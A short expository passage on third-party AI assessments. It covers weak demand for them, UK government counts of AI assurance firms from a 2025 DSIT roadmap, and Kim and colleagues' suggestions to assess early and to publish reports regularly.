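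Weak demand for outside assessments may be a larger obstacle than the methods used in them. One of the six experts whom Kim and colleagues consulted could not imagine any organisation they had worked with accepting an outside assessment, because in the expert's view internal teams know the business and the system better. The British government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market in 2024, but specialist third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Kim and colleagues suggest starting assessments before development begins, when problems are cheapest to fix, and studying whether publishing the reports regularly would pressure companies to act on them.
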